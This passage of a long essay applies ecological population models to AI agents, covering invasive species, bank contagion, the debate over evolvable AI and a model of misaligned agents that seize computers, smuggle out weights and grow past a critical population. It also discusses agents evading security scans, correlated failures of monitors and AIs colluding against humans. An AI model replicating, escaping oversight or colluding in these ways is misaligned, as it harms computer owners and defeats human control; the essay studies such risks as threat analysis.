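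The snakes' success is surprising given that Isle Royale's inbred wolves declined. Researchers at the university and the US Geological Survey found more than 19,000 places in the treesnake's genome where stretches of DNA had been duplicated, deleted or rearranged, differences that older methods mostly missed. This variation may have helped the snakes cope, although the researchers can't yet tell whether it arose before or after they reached Guam. Either way, a small founding population can't be relied on to keep an invasive species in check.

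The birds' only protection now comes from people. The Micronesian starling survives around an air base where staff trap snakes. In the north of the island, a fence with an overhang keeps snakes out of 55 hectares but lets those inside leave. The Nature Conservancy's *The Sihek (Guam Kingfisher) Finds Hope on Palmyra Atoll* reports that the Guam kingfisher is breeding in the wild for the first time in nearly 40 years, but on Palmyra, thousands of miles from the snakes.

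### The Nile perch in Lake Victoria

Lake Victoria, which Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania share, had about 500 species of small fish called haplochromine cichlids, most of them found nowhere else. In the 1970s, an hour of trawling near Mwanza, Tanzania, brought up an average of 1,140 kilograms of them, according to *Two new species of zooplanktivorous haplochromine cichlids from Lake Victoria, Tanzania*. In 1954, after catches of larger food fish had declined, somebody secretly released Nile perch, a large predator, on the Ugandan side. Officials in Uganda and Kenya added about 380 more in 1962 and 1963.

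For more than 20 years, little seemed to happen. Then perch numbers rose sharply, first in Kenya from 1979 and finally in Tanzania from 1983. Within a few years, perch had replaced most native species in fishing catches. About 200 cichlid species disappeared.

Many researchers wondered what had kept the perch population from growing rapidly for so long. One hypothesis was that cichlids ate young perch or competed with them, and that the perch multiplied only after something else had reduced the cichlids. If so, the cichlids kept the perch in check for 25 years, until their own numbers fell.

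Downing, Galic and colleagues tested in *Was Lates Late?* (2013) whether the delay needed any such explanation. They used the same equation as for rabbits alone on an island, with a growth rate of 0.73 a year, which doubles the population in a little less than a year. They started with four perch, each 20 centimeters long, and set the carrying capacity at 963,200 metric tons. Those figures give the following totals.

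| Year | Nile perch, metric tons | Share of carrying capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 0.6 | Under 0.0001% |
| 1969 | 22 | 0.002% |
| 1974 | 850 | 0.09% |
| 1979 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 1984 | 547,000 | 57% |
| 1989 | 945,000 | 98% |

Downing and colleagues defined the start of the boom as the point at which perch passed 5% of carrying capacity. In the model, the perch reach that point after about 25 years and are close to full capacity eight years later, much as happened in the lake. The perch were multiplying at full speed throughout the quiet period before the boom, but they started from so few that hardly anyone caught one. This explains the quiet period without any effect from cichlids.

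This doesn't prove that the cichlids had no effect. The timing of the boom depends heavily on the perch's growth rate, and at 0.6 a year instead of 0.73, it would begin after 31 years. Perch that bred slightly faster but met some resistance would fit the dates equally well. Downing and colleagues also think an Allee effect may have operated in parts of the lake, because the boom started in Kenya although the first perch were released in Ugandan water. But anyone watching the lake in 1974 who concluded that the native fish were keeping the perch in check would have had no good evidence for it.

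Researchers also dispute how much of the damage the perch did. In *Testing alternative hypotheses for the decline of cichlid fish in Lake Victoria*, Ngoepe, Merz and colleagues (2024) counted fossil teeth in two sediment cores from the Mwanza Gulf that cover about 200 years. Haplochromines had been declining at the deeper site since the early 1800s. At the shallower site, they increased until about 1954 and then began to decline, well before perch became common in the gulf in the 1980s. Ngoepe and colleagues attribute the start of the decline to nutrient pollution for the smaller cichlids and to heavier fishing for the larger ones, but they accept that the perch may have sped up the collapse.

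The evidence is fairly thin, since 635 teeth across 56 slices of mud is about 11 per slice, and both cores are from one gulf. Tooth counts also measure the number of cichlids, not the number of species. *Severe Bottleneck Impacted the Genomic Structure of Egg-Eating Cichlids in Lake Victoria* reconstructed past population sizes from DNA and found that the populations of four species shrank sharply from the 1970s or 1980s and recovered in the 1990s and 2000s, which matches the rise of the perch and the later return of some cichlids. The two findings are compatible, because nutrients and fishing could have reduced cichlid numbers over decades, and the perch could then have wiped out many species that would otherwise have survived.

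Since then, cannibalism and fishing have helped limit the perch. Perch eat more of their own young when cichlids are scarce. *Tropical fish in a warming world* reports that sustained fishing has lowered perch yields and that some native fish have increased again. But perch exports support millions of livelihoods, and managers want to know how to keep the stock high. The people who fish for perch would lose their income if they eliminated it, so they have a reason to leave some, much as Brin's AI hunters might leave a few plotters to catch later.

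### Resistance, missing enemies and repeated arrivals

The invasions of Guam and Lake Victoria are famous because they went so badly, so they can't show how well resident species usually resist newcomers. Pooled studies are better evidence. *Meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions* (Levine, Adler and Yelenik, 2004) combined the results of many experiments on biotic resistance, the obstruction of a newcomer by the species already present. Resident plants and plant-eaters reduced the establishment of individual invaders, and the plant-eaters were as effective as the competing plants. But Levine and colleagues found little evidence that residents ever repelled an invasion completely. Residents mostly limited an invader's numbers once it was established.

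In predator-prey models, residents repel an invader only if they push its growth rate below zero while it is still rare. If they reduce the rate but it stays positive, they only delay the invasion. When Downing and colleagues halved the perch's growth rate at low numbers in their model, the boom came in about 2004 instead of 1979 and was just as big. A 25-year delay could be very useful, provided people recognized it as a delay and prepared for the invasion.

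Experiments like these may also underestimate how well resident species resist newcomers, because ecologists tend to study plants that have already become a nuisance somewhere and give less attention to those that residents easily keep out. The high failure rate among deliberately released insects suggests that many newcomers never establish themselves, although climate and bad luck also contribute to these failures.

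Resistance can also disappear when another invader reduces the native species that provided it. On Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, introduced yellow crazy ants reduced the population of native red crabs, which had apparently kept giant African snails, another introduced species, in check. The snails then multiplied enormously.

A second explanation for invasions, enemy release, is that newcomers thrive because they have left their predators, parasites and diseases behind. The Nile perch fits this explanation in one respect, because it lives at low densities in several of its native lakes. But every introduced species leaves enemies behind, including the 90% with no documented harm, so the loss of enemies alone can't explain which ones become invasive.

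Introduced species also face unfamiliar enemies. Parker, Burkepile and Hay (2006), in *Opposing Effects of Native and Exotic Herbivores on Plant Invasions*, pooled 63 field experiments with more than 100 introduced plant species. Native plant-eaters suppressed the introduced plants, whereas introduced plant-eaters helped them. Parker and colleagues suggest that plants are especially vulnerable to unfamiliar animals with broad diets because they have not evolved to resist them. An introduced plant can therefore be vulnerable to local deer for the same reason that native plants can be vulnerable to introduced goats.

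A third explanation is simply that some species get more chances. If each arrival has a probability p of founding a lasting population, and arrivals are independent, then the probability that at least one of n arrivals succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, a single arrival will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success is 63% with 100 arrivals and 95% with 300. Inspectors who stopped nine out of ten of those 300 would lower the chance to 26%. The United States spends several million dollars a year inspecting cargo that leaves Guam for this reason. Stowaway treesnakes have turned up on other Pacific islands, in North America and in Spain, and most of these arrivals have led to no known population.

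Roy and colleagues note that some of the most troublesome invaders arrived repeatedly and by several routes. Treesnakes and perch seem not to have needed repeated introductions. The treesnake population may descend from one female, and by 1963 the perch from the secret release would already have outweighed that year's official batch twentyfold. Repeated introductions therefore help explain how species get in, but explain much less about what they do afterward. For AI agents, the number of introductions could be enormous, because starting another copy takes so few resources.

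### Adding an enemy on purpose

If a pest multiplies because it has no natural enemy, people can try to introduce one. Releasing natural enemies against pests is called biological control, and it is the closest thing in ecology to Stephenson's proposal to build AIs that prey on other AIs. An early success came in 1888, when the cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect from Australia, was killing citrus trees in California. An Australian ladybird, the vedalia beetle, and a parasitic fly brought it under control.

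Such results are uncommon. By 2010, people had made 6,158 recorded introductions of insects to control other insects. Of these, 33% led to an established population and 10% to satisfactory control of the pest. The success rate per pest is higher because people often try several enemies against the same pest. Of the 588 target species, 172 (29%) were satisfactorily controlled in at least one place. In Latin America and the Caribbean, *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents* found that 33% of 387 introduced enemy species established populations and that 45% of those, or about 15% of all the species introduced, significantly reduced the pest. For biological control of weeds, *An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control* gives a failure rate of 62%.

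The record looks better if partial control counts as success. *Predicting natural enemy efficacy in biological control using ex-ante analyses* reports 226 invasive insects and 57 weeds under partial or complete control, and only ten cases with negative outcomes. It also reports that releasing a single enemy species against an insect pest has generally worked better than releasing several. Adding more kinds of predators does not always strengthen the check, perhaps because they interfere with one another.

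Introducing a predator to control a pest can do severe damage. In 1955 Hawaii brought in the rosy wolfsnail, a predator from Florida, to eat giant African snails, which were destroying gardens. It also ate Hawaii's native tree snails. *A Hawaiian tree snail vanished from the wild* (2026) describes the return of one of these species, *Achatinella fuscobasis*, after 33 years in a laboratory. Conservationists released 50 of the snails on Oahu, inside walls that keep predators out. The cane toad is a better-known failure of the same kind. People released it in Queensland in 1935 to eat beetles in the sugar cane, but it did little to the beetles and spread across northern Australia.

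Wolfsnails and toads eat many kinds of prey, so they don't depend on the pest and can exterminate other species, as the treesnake did. Biologists now prefer specialists, which starve when their target becomes scarce and are unlikely to attack anything else. Like the foxes that eat only rabbits, a specialist normally leaves some of its prey alive, but farmers can tolerate a few scale insects.

### How far an invader gets before a check begins

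On Guam, the brown tree snake had been present for almost 40 years when Savidge published evidence that it was killing off the forest birds, and most of them were gone by then. In Lake Victoria, Nile perch were present for 25 years before their population boomed, and most of the damage followed within a decade. In both places, something eventually limited the invader, but only after it had eaten much of the native wildlife that people would have wanted to protect.

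While an invader is still rare, it multiplies by a factor of eʳᵗ during a delay of t years, where r is its growth rate. At the perch's rate, a ten-year delay means about 1,500 times as many perch. If the check also has to grow from a small start, at a rate s, its size relative to the invader changes by a factor of e⁽ˢ⁻ʳ⁾ᵗ. When s is less than r, the check falls further behind every year until the invader starts to run short of some resource. Insects that eat other insects can often breed about as fast as their prey, which may be one reason biological control works. A program that doubled every hour would double 24 times in a day, turning one copy into nearly 17 million. If an investigator took a day to respond, the supply of computers would have become the only limit on the program's growth long before then.

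People can sometimes eradicate an invasive species despite the delay. Over the past century, 88% of attempts to eradicate invasive species on 998 islands succeeded, with especially good results for vertebrates. Roy and colleagues report that eradication works best on small, slow-spreading populations in isolated places, and they consider prevention cheaper. Most attempts to eradicate or contain an invader have failed in the sea and in connected rivers and lakes, where it can return from neighboring waters.

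## Arguments and models that apply ecology to AI populations

Robert May, whose 1972 argument cast doubt on the stability of large ecosystems, later applied similar thinking to banks. After the financial crisis that began in 2007, he and Andrew Haldane, an economist at the Bank of England, studied how one bank's failure can bring down others. Their work is a useful precedent for applying ecology to AI because banks, like AI agents, are made by people and compete with one another, and because other scientists publicly disputed whether the comparison with ecosystems was good enough to act on.

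### The precedent of the banks

*Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011) models banks as a network joined by loans, in which a bank fails when its losses exceed its net worth. For example, a bank with a net worth of 4 and assets of 100, including 20 lent to other banks, fails if the other 80 loses a tenth of its value, because the loss is 8. If it had borrowed 2 from each of ten similar banks, each would lose at most 2, which it could absorb, so the failure wouldn't spread. Falling prices are more dangerous, because failing banks sell their assets in a hurry. This lowers the value of the same assets at other banks, and the damage grows with each failure.

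Banks that hold the same assets tend to fail together. Haldane and May illustrated this with N banks and N kinds of asset, each with a small, independent probability ε of crashing. If every bank holds a different asset, each fails with probability ε, and all of them fail with probability εᴺ. If every bank spreads its money evenly over all the assets, they all fail together, with probability Nᴺεᴺ/N!. With five banks and an ε of 1%, spreading the money cuts each bank's risk of failure from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 380 million, but makes the collapse of all five 26 times as likely.

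AI agents that share weights are worse off than banks that share assets, because sharing weights doesn't average out any risks. Suppose five AI monitors each miss a certain kind of fraud 1% of the time. If their errors were independent, all five would miss it once in 10 billion cases. If they were copies of one model looking at the same evidence, all five would miss it about once in 100.

Haldane and May called their models "deliberately oversimplified". They also pointed out that today's ecosystems have survived a very long process of elimination, whereas financial systems are young and governments step in to save the largest banks. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?* reports that the physicist Neil Johnson responded by calling for "rigorous statistical validation" before anyone suggested policies, and asked whether readers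 would fly in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a 747. The economist Thomas Lux was more favorable. In *Network theory is sorely required* (2011), he considered it essential to use existing knowledge of networks when studying risk in banking.

Johnson's objection is a good reason not to use a toy model to set a bank's reserves, but it is weaker against the warning about sameness, which holds for any small ε. An ecological model of AI populations may likewise show that an outcome is possible, and what it depends on, long before anyone has measured the quantities involved.

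### Breeders and ecosystems

The bank models contain no predators, and nothing in them evolves. A 2026 exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) addressed whether AI systems evolve, and under whose control. It began in April with *Evolvable AI*, in which the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned of AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

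They distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans decide which systems to copy, as farmers decide which cows to breed. In an ecosystem scenario, systems compete openly, and whatever copies itself most successfully becomes common, whether or not anybody wants it. They argue that selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

A breeder can also lose control. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that evade it. Suppose a security scan cannot detect ten of 1,000 rogue agents, and a sweep deletes 99% of the others. About ten of each kind remain. If both kinds multiply at the same rate until there are 1,000 agents again, half will be undetectable,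 and the next sweep will delete just under half the population instead of nearly all of it. The defended algae in Yoshida and colleagues' flasks spread in much the same way, but they grew more slowly, which let the undefended type return. Detectable agents would not return this way if being undetectable carried no disadvantage.

Müller and colleagues add that developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape, whereas people have bred farm animals for traits such as milk and meat, which do not. AI could also evolve faster than organisms do, because a system can pass on what it has learned and can design improvements instead of waiting for beneficial mutations. Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under complete, centralized human control.

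The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that AI is domesticated. His *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) emphasizes selection pressures and who controls reproduction. In his view, humans firmly control AI reproduction and select so strongly for obedience and helpfulness that AIs become annoyingly eager to please. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he applies this argument to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites its own coding agents and keeps the promising ones. Müller and colleagues consider the program a step toward an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that humans wrote the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring.

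They also disagree about models with public weights, which anyone can copy and modify. Müller and colleagues say their development looks less like husbandry and more like ecology, because some users will select for virality, evasion of filters or skill at attacking computers. Boudry argues that a criminal who selects for such traits is still a breeder, and that thousands of breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one dangerous type, just as dog owners have produced both poodles and huskies. He is right that this isn't blind selection. But a breeder who succeeds in making an agent that spreads without permission will no longer control how it reproduces, so bad breeding is one way an ecosystem scenario could begin.

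Boudry doubts that greater intelligence makes an AI want to escape, and notes that chess computers became far stronger than grandmasters without becoming harder to control. The example is weaker than it looks, because a chess program can only choose chess moves. An agent that can write code and rent servers has many more ways to get out of control, even if its only goal is to finish its task.

In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behavior, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a catastrophe, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, since about one model in 20 with that rate would pass every test by luck. At a million uses a day, such a model would fail 300 times a day if people used it the way the developer had tested it. Boudry responds in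 *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged only by appearance and behavior until recently. That is true, but a developer's mistake is repeated in every copy of the model rather than confined to one litter.

The reply also appeals to the precautionary principle, the idea that lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying precautions when the possible damage is serious or irreversible. Boudry objects that this ignores what people lose by going without a technology, and gives nuclear power as an example. He accepts that a true catastrophe might justify a special rule.

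### What both sides concede

The two sides disagree less about AI that reproduces without human control. *The Selfish Machine*, an earlier paper by Simon Friederich and Boudry, accepts that such AIs could pose a grave danger to human societies if they competed in a truly Darwinian way. Boudry thinks it plausible that some will eventually get loose, by accident or through malice, and that eliminating them all would be very hard. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues grant that AI may have taken only the first steps toward an ecosystem scenario. They cite tests in which models copied themselves, but say this ability did not evolve.

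This agreement is a problem for anyone who hopes that AIs will keep one another in check the way wild species do. Lotka and Volterra's equations describe populations whose numbers depend on feeding, breeding and dying, and nobody chooses which animals breed. AI populations would come closest to this in an ecosystem scenario, which both sides of the PNAS exchange want to prevent. As long as humans decide what to copy, that decision is the main limit on an AI population. Stephenson's hope for something like natural competition therefore depends on giving up a form of control that even the more optimistic side considers essential. Brin's scheme would let humans keep that control, since they could ration supercomputer time and stop providing it whenever they liked.

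Boudry is still fairly calm about escaped AIs. He expects an arms race that neither side wins for good, as with computer viruses, and argues that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. That may be true of species that have lived together for a long time, but those are the species that survived. Gause's *Didinium* ate every *Paramecium* in the dish, and the treesnake eliminated most of Guam's forest birds. A newly escaped AI would be more like the snake than like a parasite that has long lived with its host. Boudry himself mentions one exception, the large animals that human hunters wiped out during the last ice age, but answers that feral AIs would face domesticated AIs and not "large and dumb animals". His optimism therefore depends on domesticated AIs, which he wants to hunt the feral ones, and he doesn't explain what would make them multiply when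 their prey did.

### From warnings to thresholds

Regulators who accepted the distinction between breeding and ecology would still need to know when a real system was passing from one to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that they check for five properties:

- The system can start new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
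- It can vary these, for example by rewriting its own instructions.
- Something selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding shutdown.
- It can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud services, robots or the like.

A system with all five has everything evolution requires. Any one of them may be harmless, and a capable model can lack most of them, so Rana and Singh want regulators to assess the whole system around a model, not just the model. They describe an agent that refined its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. Under their proposals, developers of high-impact systems would keep records of descent for prompts, tools and modified models. No system could acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and every variant would carry a signature that its developer could revoke.

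Pedigrees would help investigators trace a harmful trait to its source and find other systems that had inherited it. But Rana and Singh's thresholds are mostly prohibitions, and they give no number at which a population becomes dangerous. Geist and colleagues take a more quantitative approach, with three indicators of AI risk. The population models described earlier suggest that regulators might also want to measure whether a group of agents adds members faster than it loses them. Another 2026 model calculates this.

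### A population that grows only when it is large

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) consider misaligned agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such agents might steal access to a company's AI service, break into computers and install a public model there, smuggle out their own weights, or recruit agents that are already running. Crawley and Tanaka count an agent only if it is active and can help add more agents. A copied file of weights doesn't count until someone or something runs it, and a controller with a dozen subagents counts as one agent if they act as one system.

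Suppose first that N agents work separately. During each attempt, which lasts a time τ, every agent has a probability q of succeeding, and a success adds κ new agents on average. Meanwhile a fraction μ of the population disappears because agents run out of money, lose access or get shut down. The population then changes according to

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The agent population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is less. The number of agents, N, doesn't affect which happens, because doubling N doubles both additions and losses.

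Now suppose they work together on one attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N) and lets each agent add κ more. The equation becomes

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

If larger groups succeed more often, a small population can shrink while a large one of exactly the same agents grows.

To estimate how p(N) rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. If each step has ten options, it takes ten times as many agents to explore one step further. They assume that each further step resolves a constant share of the cases that would otherwise fail. If N₀ agents succeed with probability p₀, it follows that

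p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

where β measures the gain from collaboration. Every doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting κp(N) equal to μ gives the critical population:

N_crit = N₀[(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, β is 0.035, and the population needs a 20% success rate to replace its losses. Each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by only 2.4%, but repeated doublings raise the success rate to 20% at a critical population of about 463. The results below use the same figures and assume that κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, so μ/κ is 0.2.

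| Agents | Chance of success | Added per 100 agents | Lost per 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 5.0 | 10 |
| 100 | 16% | 7.8 | 10 |
| 463 | 20% | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 11.1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 14.1 | 10 |

A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see their number fall and might conclude that the model could not sustain a population, even though a thousand copies of the same model would increase in number.

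This is an Allee effect, named after the ecologist Warder Clyde Allee. In 1932 he and a colleague found that goldfish exposed to colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. An Allee effect is weak if small populations still grow, but more slowly than larger ones, and strong if populations below some critical size shrink. The effect in Crawley and Tanaka's model is strong.

A strong Allee effect can make a population easier to contain. In Gause's dishes, one surviving *Paramecium* was enough to start the prey growing again, but in an agent population with this effect, a cleanup that cut 5,000 agents to 400 would probably succeed, because the remaining 400 would decline by themselves. The effect also makes cooperation between populations more dangerous. Two groups of 300 compatible agents would each die out if they stayed apart, but if they pooled their work, the combined group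 of 600 would grow.

The figure of 463 is only an illustration, and small changes in β change it greatly because the exponent contains 1/β. Crawley and Tanaka estimated β from published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069 depending on how much reasoning the model did. With the other figures unchanged, those values give critical populations from about 1,780 down to 88. Each estimate rests on only three group sizes (1, 4 and 16 agents), and the test did not require the agents to add members to a population. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that existing populations are near a threshold. They recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled settings, and repeat the measurements for each new model.

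Collaboration may also work less well than Crawley and Tanaka assume in their main model. If agents duplicate some of one another's work, the threshold in one variant rises to 1,714. If a shared communication channel limits the work they can do together, the population may not grow at any size. In another variant, coordination becomes so difficult in large groups that the population grows only between about 761 and 2,610 agents. Larger populations shrink back toward 2,610, which is density dependence caused by crowding. But Crawley and Tanaka note that agents able to divide into separate teams would avoid this limit.

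### The missing predator

In the main model, nothing restrains a population once it passes the threshold. The loss fraction μ is constant, so no predator responds to the agents' growth, and κ is constant, so computers never become scarce. The agents are like rabbits hunted by a fixed number of foxes. The rabbits die out if they breed slowly, but otherwise their population keeps growing.

If investigators cause most losses, it is generous to assume that they remove a constant fraction of agents, because they would have to shut down 46 agents per attempt when there are 463 and 1,000 when there are 10,000. If they could never handle more than 46 cases per attempt, they would remove only 4.6% of a population of 1,000, which would then grow by 6.5% per attempt instead of 1.1%. Keeping a population of 10,000 from growing would require about 1,400 shutdowns per attempt.

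Crawley and Tanaka suggest that losses might instead rise with population size, because larger groups are easier to detect. In their model, if the agents in the table lost 15 per 100 instead of 10, the critical population would be about 21,000 instead of 463. Quick, reliable shutdown could therefore be very effective before a population began growing rapidly, provided the agents did not learn to avoid it.

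Scarcity would also stop the growth eventually. Suppose the computers that agents could take over would support 100,000 of them, and κ fell steadily to zero as the population approached that number. With the other figures from the table, growth would stop at about 36,000 agents, nearly 80 times the critical population. By then, people would have lost control of a great many computers.

AIs that hunt harmful agents would need a numerical response to act like foxes, meaning that their numbers would have to rise when prey became more common. This response depends on e, the number of new predators per prey eaten. An AI gains nothing from catching a harmful agent unless somebody arranges a reward, so e is zero by default.

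One way to raise e would be to let the hunter keep the computers it clears and run more copies of itself on them. This would be the closest equivalent to predation, because it would not require human payment or approval. But the computers usually belong to somebody, so a hunter that kept them would be doing what it was supposed to prevent, and its population would be growing outside human control. If it returned them to their owners, it would gain nothing from clearing them.

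The other way is for people to pay. Companies that suffer attacks may buy more protection, which gives security firms money to run more agents. This is a kind of numerical response, but it depends on somebody noticing the attacks, and then on budgets and contracts. It also rewards firms for selling protection, whether or not they catch harmful agents. Brin's ration of supercomputer time would tie the reward to each catch, though somebody would still have to check the accusations.

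### Rivals that make a deal

Unlike foxes and rabbits, AIs might be able to agree to stop fighting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has argued that having many equally powerful AIs with different goals would not be enough to save humans, since the AIs could cooperate well enough to act as one. A post on the blog Bayesian Investor weighs this argument against *Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book that expresses the hope that a variety of AIs can reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. The post points out that the constitution works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude.

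In the extreme case, the AIs would read one another's code and work out how much each could expect to win by fighting. They would then all adopt a single utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes, that gave each at least that much. Suppose two equally strong AIs compete for 100 units of computing power, and a fight would destroy 30. Each can expect 35 units from fighting, so both would prefer to split the 100 evenly and get 50 each. The AIs could agree to this without any goodwill toward each other, and the deal could leave humans with none of the computing power.

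The post replies that such deals may be hard to verify, because an AI's values may not fit into an explicit utility function, and an AI that displays its code could be running different code or hiding some of its data. It also argues that AIs at roughly human level are unlikely to cooperate this closely, because evolution has shaped humans to understand each other, while developers have had less reason to build that skill into AIs.

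These difficulties make a full merger less likely, but rivals can benefit from a deal without being certain that the other side will keep it. In the example, suppose an AI that keeps the deal gets 50 units if its rival is honest and nothing if its rival cheats. On average, it does better than by fighting as long as the chance of being cheated is below 30%. The more destructive the fight would be, the more doubt the rivals can tolerate. This weakens Wenger's deterrence argument, because the fear of mutual destruction that is supposed to keep superintelligences small also gives them a strong reason to negotiate.

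The post describes proposals by the researcher Eric Drexler to make collusion harder. Different AIs would compete to answer a question while others criticized the answers, so that any one critic could expose a deception. The AIs would keep no memory between tasks and would receive only the information each task required. The post estimates a 50% chance that this approach would give people enough time to find something more stable, and warns that a typical software developer won't naturally pay for such precautions. Developers also have a commercial reason to let agents share what they know. They already train some leading models to delegate work to other agents, and sharing information makes this much easier.

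## Experiments with populations of programs and AI agents

In 1990 the ecologist Tom Ray put a single program into Tierra, his small world inside a computer. The program was 80 instructions long and did nothing but copy itself. Tierra gave each copy a share of the processor's time and introduced random errors into the copies. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Tierra also deleted the oldest programs and those that produced the most errors. Unlike the equations for AI populations, Tierra contained real programs, which could change in ways Ray had not planned.

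### Parasites in Tierra

Short programs take less time to copy, so they soon had an advantage. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported in 1992 that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

Some of the new programs were parasites. They had lost the instructions for copying themselves and ran those of a neighboring program, their host. A parasite had less to copy than its host, so it could multiply faster. But as parasites became common, hosts became scarce, and many parasites failed to find one. When Ray ran hosts and parasites together without mutation, their numbers went through cycles like those in Lotka and Volterra's equations.

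Mutation made some hosts immune. These hosts kept no record of their own size and position in memory, so a parasite that ran their code lost track of what it had to copy. According to an account in the archive of the Ars Electronica festival, the drawback of this defense was that an immune host had to remeasure itself before every copy. Immune hosts often spread and devastated the parasites. In some runs, parasites then evolved to remeasure themselves too.

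Other hosts captured a parasite's processor time when it began to run their code, and used that time to copy themselves. Ray (1996) called these hosts hyper-parasites and reported that they could rapidly eliminate the parasites. Each capture produced more hyper-parasites. AI investigators would lack this numerical response unless somebody paid them. Hyper-parasites also had processor time of their own, so they could survive when parasites became rare and, like the treesnakes on Guam, exterminate their prey.

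The hyper-parasites eliminated the parasites, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build AIs that prey on harmful ones. But they also competed with ordinary hosts for memory, as the parasites had, so eliminating the parasites did not reserve any memory for the hosts.

### Parasites and diversity in Avida

Avida is a later system in which programs earn processor time by performing logical tasks. Parasites cannot earn any, so they use their hosts' time. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that a parasite can infect a host only if they have at least one task in common. A host that performs only unusual tasks therefore escapes most parasites. If its descendants become common, parasites that perform those tasks can spread too.

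Each type of host therefore does better when it is rare, which is a stabilizing mechanism in Chesson's sense. *Environmental change makes robust ecological networks fragile* cites earlier research in which parasites kept hosts diverse in Avida. Hosts and parasites also adapt to one another, and *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* reports that this produced more complex programs.

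Something similar might happen among AI models. If criminals designed their attacks for the most popular model, users would have a reason to switch to rarer ones. But in Avida, the advantage of being rare depends on a matching rule that the software's designers wrote. Rare AI models would have no advantage against an attack that worked equally well on every model.

Variety in these systems could persist for a while, but it did not keep growing. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* says researchers had long recognized this limit in both Tierra and Avida, and that it probably arises because the programs quickly exhaust what a fairly simple environment offers. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) reaches the same conclusion about virtual worlds in general and doubts that bigger and longer runs would be enough to change it. For AI populations to restrain one another, variety has to last, though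 it need not grow forever. Even that was not assured in Tierra, where hyper-parasites could eliminate a whole way of life.

The programs also ran under limits they could not alter. Ray fixed the size of the memory, and no program could escape the routine that removed old ones, much as no organism in a chemostat can escape the outflow.

### Predators and prey that learn

Programs in Tierra changed only through mutation and selection, but AI agents can also learn from experience. Several groups have simulated predators and prey that learn by reinforcement learning, in which an individual tries different actions, tracks how well each one worked, and comes to prefer those that worked best. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that learning by predators tends to stabilize these systems, while learning by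 prey often causes oscillations and sometimes collapse.

One possible reason is that predators that learn respond sooner when prey increase, whereas prey that learn weaken the predators' response. In a scheme like Brin's, the plotters would be the prey, and they would have at least as much reason to learn as the hunters.

The review also describes three species that compete as in rock, paper, scissors, where each can beat one of the others and loses to the third. In the standard version, all three coexist if individuals move slowly, but not if they move quickly. When individuals learn where to move, extinction becomes rare even at high speed. They learn to flee their predators and to stay near their prey, and coexistence is at risk if one habit becomes much stronger than the other. All members of a species share one table of scores, so they all immediately know what any one of them learns.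 AI agents that shared an updated model would learn in a similar way.

In *The Less Intelligent the Elements, the More Intelligent the Whole*, Fioretti and Policarpi (2020) gave predators and prey different rules for deciding when to breed. They started from a standard simulation of wolves and sheep in which the sheep never run out of food, and ran it 1,000 times with each rule. In the table, "Extrapolate" means that a population bred according to how much the other population had changed over the last five steps.

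| Rule | Both die out | Only prey survive | Both survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 41% | 58.7% | 0.3% |
| Predators stop breeding when they outnumber prey | 2.8% | 0.5% | 96.7% |
| Predators extrapolate | 0% | 8.4% | 91.6% |
| Prey extrapolate | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Both extrapolate | 17.9% | 2.4% | 79.7% |

The results for one-sided learning agree with the review. Predators that restrained themselves or looked ahead usually kept both populations alive, while prey that looked ahead drove both extinct. Fioretti and Policarpi count coexistence as a success, but it would not be one if the prey were dangerous AI agents.

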